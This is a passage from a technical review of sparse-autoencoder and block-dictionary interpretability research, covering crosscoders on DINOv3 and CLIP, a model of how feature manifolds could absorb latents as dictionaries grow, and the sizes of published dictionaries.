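Jerpelea and Ananthram tried a dictionary with 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks, but it was unsuccessful. When they selected blocks by norm, most line segments ended up in three-dimensional blocks and the curved features collapsed. Penalizing larger blocks didn't help, and neither did replacing the fixed number of active blocks with thresholds and a penalty on how many were active.

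A simple calculation suggests why selecting by norm favors large blocks, while dividing the norm by the square root of the block's size favors small ones. An unrelated activation still has some length inside a block's subspace, typically about $\sqrt{3}$ times as much in three dimensions as in one. Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ corrects for this interference but also shrinks the code of a feature that is present. All features in the benchmark have the same average size. If that size is 1, a sphere in its three-dimensional block would score 0.58 after the division, while a segment in its one-dimensional block would still score 1.

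### Spread-out features in real vision models

Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained blocks of three on DINOv3 and CLIP, then removed or added blocks while the models processed labeled photographs. The blocks affected the features they represented, but most features were spread over several blocks, so the researchers had to remove quite a few at once to see the effect. They don't say how many of these cases resemble the two-way splits in the artificial data. Some features may need more than three dimensions.

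Labels can help gather a feature into one block. Chang and Krutsylo initialize each block with the main directions in image patches that show one kind of object. To test whether the benefit extends to other objects, they left some categories out of the guidance and chose the best block for each afterwards. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, that block detected 66.1% of the image crops containing its object, compared with 59.2% for vanilla blocks trained with the same object losses. The improvement is modest, and the method still needs labeled objects to guide the rest of the dictionary.

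### Blocks shared between two models

Researchers use crosscoders to find out which features two models have in common, so the merging of unrelated features in one block is a serious problem. Suppose a feature found only in model A lies along a line, and one found only in model B lies on a circle. A three-dimensional block can store both as

$$z_g = (a,\; \cos\theta,\; \sin\theta).$$

Model A's decoder ignores the last two coordinates, and model B's decoder ignores the first. Both reconstructions are perfect, and the two features use only one active block. The loss therefore rewards merging them, even though the merged block would look like a feature that the models share.

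After reserved blocks had reduced such mergers in artificial data, Jerpelea and Ananthram trained a crosscoder on DINOv3 and CLIP with 4,096 shared blocks and 2,048 reserved for each model. It explained 71% of the variance in DINOv3 and 66% in CLIP. To check which features it had learned, they looked for matches to blocks from dictionaries trained on each model separately:

| | DINOv3 dictionary | CLIP dictionary |
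|---|---|---|
| Blocks with a match in the crosscoder | 82% | 53% |
| Matches among shared blocks | 26% | 62% |
| Matches among DINOv3's reserved blocks | 73% | 5% |
| Matches among CLIP's reserved blocks | 1% | 33% |

The crosscoder missed almost half of the CLIP dictionary. Most of the CLIP blocks it recovered were shared. This could be because many of CLIP's visual features also exist in DINOv3, or because features exclusive to CLIP are harder to learn. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

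### How manifolds could use up a growing dictionary

For standard SAEs, curved features raise a different concern. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models training as a choice of how many latents $n_i$ to give each feature $i$:

$$\min \sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

Here $p_i$ is how often the feature occurs, $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it with $n_i$ latents, and $N$ is the size of the dictionary. If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, a second latent for the same feature does not reduce the loss. The best SAE then gives one latent to each of the $N$ most frequent features, and a larger dictionary always finds more features.

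A manifold can keep benefiting from extra latents. Suppose the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$ and frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the optimum, one more latent reduces the total loss equally wherever it goes, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the most frequent features take up a fixed share of the latents no matter how large the dictionary is. The number of features found then grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the number of latents. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary with ten times as many latents would recover only five times as many features.

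A single manifold can cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most frequent feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold. With $\beta = 0.05$, the last latent added to the manifold would still lower the loss about as much as a latent for the three-millionth feature.

Whether this happens in real SAEs depends on the shape of the features. In experiments with points on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, with a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05. But when the points' distance from the center varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis.

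The form of the encoder may explain the difference. A latent that fires when the activation extends more than 0.9 along its direction covers about 26 degrees on either side of that direction at radius 1. At radius 2 it covers 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never fires, so it can't represent the same arc at every radius. The weekday points in GPT-2 vary in radius, so training may not assign many latents to their circle. The paper calls this probably the strongest argument against its concern.

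The evidence from trained SAEs is less clear. In two SAEs for Gemma, the firing frequency of latents fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. The paper cites these exponents as suggesting an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in the paper's model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these values would make $\alpha$ negative, and $\beta$ could not then be smaller than $\alpha$. The frequencies of latents may also differ from those of the features.

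If many latents covered one manifold, neighboring atoms should point in almost the same direction. Few did in the Gemma SAEs, but many did in an SAE for InceptionV1, though some of those atoms may be duplicates. The paper does not settle whether real SAEs waste many latents on one manifold.

In a dictionary of individual latents, the number of latents on a manifold could keep growing. A block dictionary should be less vulnerable to this, because one block can cover a whole subspace and further blocks would add little. Even if a feature splits over two blocks, the waste is limited.

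### How large are the published dictionaries?

The largest published runs of the main designs are still small compared with the largest standard SAEs:

| Design | Network | Dictionary | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, Dalili and Mahdavi | Mistral-7B | 4,096 blocks of eight | 500 million tokens |
| Blocks, Fel and colleagues | DINOv3 | 32,768 blocks of up to four | not stated |
| Block crosscoder, Jerpelea and Ananthram | DINOv3 and CLIP | 8,192 blocks | not stated |
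| Mixture of factor analyzers, Shafran and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B | 32,000 regions with ten loadings each | 100 million activations |
| Standard SAE, Gao and colleagues (2024) | GPT-4 | 16 million latents | 40 billion tokens |

Some standard SAEs are smaller. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a suite of SAEs for three Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The SAEs for the smallest model have 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with about 9 billion tokens of text set aside for training. The block dictionary for Mistral-7B is comparable in size, with 32,768 atoms, but was trained on far less data. Curved-coordinate and transformation models have no comparable runs on language models.

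Block dictionaries have stayed small, but compute doesn't seem to be the reason. Dalili and Mahdavi used one GPU per run, and producing Mistral-7B's activations took far longer than training dictionaries on them. If training time grows in proportion to the number of atoms, it would match the time needed to produce the activations at about 800,000 atoms.

It is less certain that the benefits of blocks would hold at larger sizes. In DINOv3, blocks gave better reconstruction than single directions, but this advantage shrank as the number of blocks grew. Fel and colleagues' explanation is that a wide dictionary can cover one feature with several small blocks. The maps of where blocks fire were also smoother, and that advantage grew with the number of blocks. In GPT-2, SASA's lead in family absorption almost disappeared in the largest dictionary when 240 coordinates were active.

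Larger standard SAEs can also do worse than smaller ones. When He and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention layers with SAE reconstructions, SAEs with 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less consistently than those with 16,000 at the same number of active latents. They suspect that the larger dictionaries split features more finely, but did not test this.

The best block size may differ between networks. Blocks of 16 had an average stable rank of about 5.3 in MolmoAct2, the model in the October 2026 robot study, compared with roughly three in DINOv3.

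Nobody seems to have published a block dictionary for a language model larger than Mistral-7B, which dates from 2023, or for any of the leading models of 2026. It also appears that nobody has trained one with millions of blocks, or measured how absorption and splitting change as a language model's block dictionary grows to that size.
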